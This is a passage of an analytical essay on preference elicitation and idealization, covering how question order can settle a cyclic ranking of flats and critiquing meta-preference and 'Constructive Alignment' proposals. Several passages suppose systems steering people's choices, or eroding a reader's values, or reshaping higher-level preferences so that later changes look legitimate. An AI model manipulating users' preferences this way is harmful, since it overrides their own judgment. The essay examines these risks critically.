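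A system can determine which option a person appears to prefer through its choice of questions, even if no one designed it to. Suppose a person prefers flat A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the system asks about two of these pairs and infers the third preference by assuming that the person is consistent. If it asks about A and B, then B and C, it infers that the person prefers A to C and ranks A first. If it asks about B and C, then C and A, it ranks B first. Each time, the inference replaces the person's actual preference between the two flats it didn't ask about. The order of comparisons also determines the result in a knockout, where the winner of the first comparison meets the remaining flat. With these preferences the remaining flat always wins, so whoever arranges the comparisons can choose the result.

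The content of the questions could matter as well as their order. In Häubl and Murray's experiment, shoppers gave more weight to the product attributes that a shopping agent had asked about. A long conversation about commuting might therefore lead this person to B, and one about parks and walks to C. Giving an early answer may also strengthen the preference behind it. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, most commonly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

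A perfectly balanced cycle is the hardest case. Suppose instead that the person picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, but C over A only 55% of the time. The ranking A, B, C then matches 72% of choices on average, compared with 55% for C, A, B and 48% for B, C, A, which is a reason to give up the judgment that C is better than A. Yet a system that asked only about B and C, and then C and A, would still arrive at B, C, A 44% of the time. It would then infer that the person prefers B to A, even though they would pick A over B 90% of the time. Asking about A and B directly would usually expose the problem.

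Once someone has adopted one of the rankings, it is harder to detect that there were others. Like raters trained to follow a rule, the person would probably pass the consistency tests proposed for chatbot training. Fixing the questions in advance, in the spirit of counterfactual reward learning, would stop a system from choosing an order that served its objective, but the designers would still have to choose an order themselves.

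### Whether there is a ranking underneath

The argument fails if people already have consistent preferences that their choices obscure. Infante and colleagues think preference purification depends on assuming that such preferences exist. They say economists implicitly picture a person as an "inner rational agent" with consistent goals, inside a psychological shell that causes errors. They object that economists take the inner agent's rationality for granted and never explain the psychology that would produce it.

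Thoma agrees that an inner rational agent would make the consistency real, but finds the idea implausible. If the flat hunter had such an agent, at least one of the three choices would have gone against the person's better judgment at the time. That sometimes happens, as when someone buys a cigarette while wishing not to, but there is no sign of it here, since the person used the same rule each time and believed every answer.

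Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification without assuming an inner agent. Beck relies instead on structural rationality, which concerns how a person's preferences fit together. On this view, the purified ranking is one the person ought to have, whether or not they already have it. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but all three rankings of the flats are equally coherent. According to Thoma, Beck answers such worries by appealing to additional reasons for choosing one result. Thoma accepts that there may be good reasons to favor healthier choices, for example, but points out that economists who do so are no longer simply deferring to the person.

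This risk arises in practice. Thoma notes that advocates of nudges (changes in how options are presented that leave people free to choose) tend to assume that shoppers really prefer the healthier food. Some methods for removing bias from risky choices also assume that people would rather be neutral about risk. In both cases, the analyst's values may fill a gap in the person's own preferences, but the result still appears to describe what that person wants.

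Many psychologists doubt that people usually have a complete ranking to find. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) argues that people often build their preferences while answering. The evidence includes preference reversals, in which two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite orderings. Slovic contrasts views about values by borrowing a joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

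Some answers are still better than others. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) compared measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and proposed a "building code" for doing it well. A preference is badly built if it rests on a false belief, or on one attribute that happened to catch the person's attention. So someone can accept that a procedure creates preferences and still prefer one procedure to another. But more than one answer may meet the code. The flat hunter could have accurate information, consider every attribute carefully and still have three acceptable ways to resolve the cycle.

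People can become more consistent when inconsistency loses them money. In a typical preference reversal, someone chooses a likely small prize over a long shot but puts a higher price on the long shot. Suppose the prices are $4 for the safer bet and $6 for the long shot. A trader can sell this person the long shot for $6, swap it for the safer bet and buy that back for $4, making $2. In a 1990 experiment by Chu and Chu, traders exploited people's reversals until the reversals stopped. Losing money may have made people notice a mistake and act on preferences they had all along, or it may have taught them to be consistent in any way that stopped the losses. The person in this example could end the trader's profit by lowering the price of the long shot, raising the price of the safer bet or starting to choose the long shot. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to vary the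 trades and see whether people who started with the same reversal ended up with the same ranking.

### Endorsement after the fact

Defenders of idealization can reply that people would endorse the result. If the flat hunter reflects, settles on B and is glad to have done so, an outsider seems to have little reason to object.

Later endorsement is weak evidence, however, because the procedure may produce that too. Someone who has come to rank flats by commute will be glad to have thought about commuting, but if a different conversation had led them to C, they would be glad to have thought about nature. Either result would pass the test of later endorsement, and so would the result of successful brainwashing. A performatively stable predictor similarly fits the data that its own use produces.

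Asking the earlier self to approve the outcome has the opposite problem, because it can block moral progress as well as manipulation. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the extrapolated outcome and approve or reject it. But he also points out that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including some who would have welcomed the end of slavery.

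A better test would compare endorsements across procedures. Researchers could find people with the same preference cycle, randomly assign them to different question orders, and then show each group the reasoning that led the others to different choices. If most people who had settled on B or C moved to A, while those on A stayed, that would be some evidence for A. If everyone kept the option they had settled on, their endorsement would mostly reflect the order of the questions.

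### Agreement across procedures

Another reply is to run many reasonable procedures and keep only what they agree on. In the flat example, this correctly finds nothing, because no flat beats another in all three repaired rankings. Taking a majority vote doesn't help, because it brings back the original cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A in two rankings each.

Partial agreement among the procedures can still be useful. If the person were also offered a flat D that was tiny, damp, remote and far from any park, all the procedures would put it last. A system could then confidently steer the person away from D while leaving the choice among A, B and C alone. Thoma discusses a similar framework by the economists Bernheim and Rangel, which ranks one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If this person's pick from all three flats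 changed with the order of the listings, the framework would leave A, B and C unranked. Thoma presents two ways forward for economists, using such frameworks or adopting a less subjective idea of welfare, and considers the choice between them partly moral and political.

Arbital reaches a similar position with pizza. Someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. An AI could work out what this person would ask for after learning about the cycle. If the answer varied wildly with how the AI explained the problem, it could fall back on something simpler:

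- give the person whatever they would pick from all three toppings at once;
- offer the topping they would enjoy most;
- let them choose, and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.

The fallback is sensible because it treats variation between explanations as a sign that there is nothing definite to find. But the AI has to try several explanations to notice it. The first two alternatives may also recommend different toppings, so only the last avoids choosing among them for the person.

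Yudkowsky is more relaxed about disagreement. He accepts that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different "self-consistent attractors", meaning end points that each meet their own standards, or might converge on the same one. He would be content with several end points as long as each was a good place to live. This is reasonable if all of them are good, but it gives up the claim that the procedure found the one thing humanity wanted, and someone still has to judge what counts as good.

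Even complete agreement between idealization procedures wouldn't prove that a preference existed beforehand, because the procedures may share an assumption. Proposals for idealizing preferences usually call for calm, well-informed, unhurried reflection. Franklin and colleagues observe that some people feel their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments, and cite research in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones. Procedures based on calm reflection could all agree and still miss what these people consider their true preferences. Agreement between very different procedures is better evidence that a preference was already there.

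### Preferences about changing

The choice of procedure could also be left to the person. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that systems should learn what people want to want. They distinguish four combinations:

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of feeling that way | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
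| Disapproves of feeling that way | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

People also have preferences about their future tastes. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that slowly changed this taste would help that person, but a penalty based on a random feed, like Carroll's, could discourage the change. Ashton and Franklin conclude that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

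Finally, people care about how their preferences change. Someone might be glad to become more interested in politics by reading widely but object to being manipulated into the same interest. Ashton and Franklin call preferences of this kind preference-change preferences. They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change the viewer's preferences, much as film classifications warn people about content.

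This reply can break some ties using the person's own views. If the flat hunter has long wanted to become someone who spends more time outdoors, that is a reason to choose C regardless of the order of the questions. Ashton and Franklin also cite work suggesting that such higher-level preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy.

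But preferences about preferences can also be inconsistent or unformed, and asking about them can shape them. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak preference about preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one, so someone still has to decide how to weigh them. Using an idealized version of the person to decide wouldn't solve this, because the designers would first have to choose how to idealize. Franklin and colleagues point out that the usual conditions for idealizing, such as full information and freedom from pressure, are themselves preferences about preferences. A person who doesn't share them has no obvious reason to accept the result.

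Consent raises a further problem in the flat example. If the system only asks, "Shall I help you sort out your priorities?", the person doesn't know that the order of the questions will decide the result. If it explains that one order leads to A, another to B and another to C, the person is in effect choosing a flat again, and their preferences still form a cycle.

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender might change people's higher-level preferences and so make its other changes to their preferences look legitimate. They leave open how easy this would be. Recording those higher-level preferences before the system starts work would at least make later changes to them visible.

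### Coherence as a target

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will help to form people's preferences, and try to set limits on how they do it. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Their first limit concerns conflict between these layers:

Σ_t γ^t × D(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε,

where θ_t is the person's preferences at time t, s_t is the state of the world and of the person's beliefs about it, and D measures how far the layers recommend incompatible actions. The factor γ can make later conflict count for less, and ε is the amount of conflict that designers will tolerate.

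The framework also limits how much people may regret the outcome and how far and how fast their preferences may move from a baseline. It forbids making people's factual beliefs less accurate. When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open.

Suppose a reader spends every evening watching short videos but values reading novels. The conflict counts as 1 each evening, with no discounting, and the designers tolerate a total of 5 over ten evenings. If the system leaves the reader alone, the total is 10, which exceeds the limit. If it eliminates the conflict after four evenings, the total is 4. It could eliminate the conflict by making novels more tempting or by making the reader care less about them.

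Kanwal and Tran clearly prefer the first solution, since they want practical choices to serve deeper commitments, but the formula doesn't require it. One measure of conflict they suggest, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is symmetric, so it depends only on how differently two layers would guide behavior. It falls to zero when either layer changes to match the other.

The other limits may not prevent the second solution. Regret in the framework depends on the person's final preferences, so a reader who no longer cares about novels has little to regret. The reader can also lose interest in novels without believing anything false. The limit on influence restricts this change, but it restricts the better solution equally unless designers give extra weight to changes in values. If they set the limit tightly enough to block both solutions, no policy can satisfy all the limits, because leaving the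 reader alone also breaks one.

The target therefore does encourage the problem, though a small change would reduce it. Kanwal and Tran describe ε as the conflict that the system may "induce", but their formula also counts conflict the person already had. Designers could subtract the conflict expected under the baseline, which the framework already uses to measure influence. Leaving the reader alone would then count as no conflict, and the limit would apply only to conflict the system added. The system might still resolve old conflicts if that raised its estimate of the reader's well-being, but the coherence limit would no longer force it to.

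Some people may also want to stay torn. Franklin and colleagues describe the desire for consistency as one more preference, which people can hold strongly, weakly or not at all. Kanwal and Tran's advice to keep people's options open could protect someone who isn't ready to choose between videos and novels. It is the only one of their five principles that they don't express as a formal constraint.
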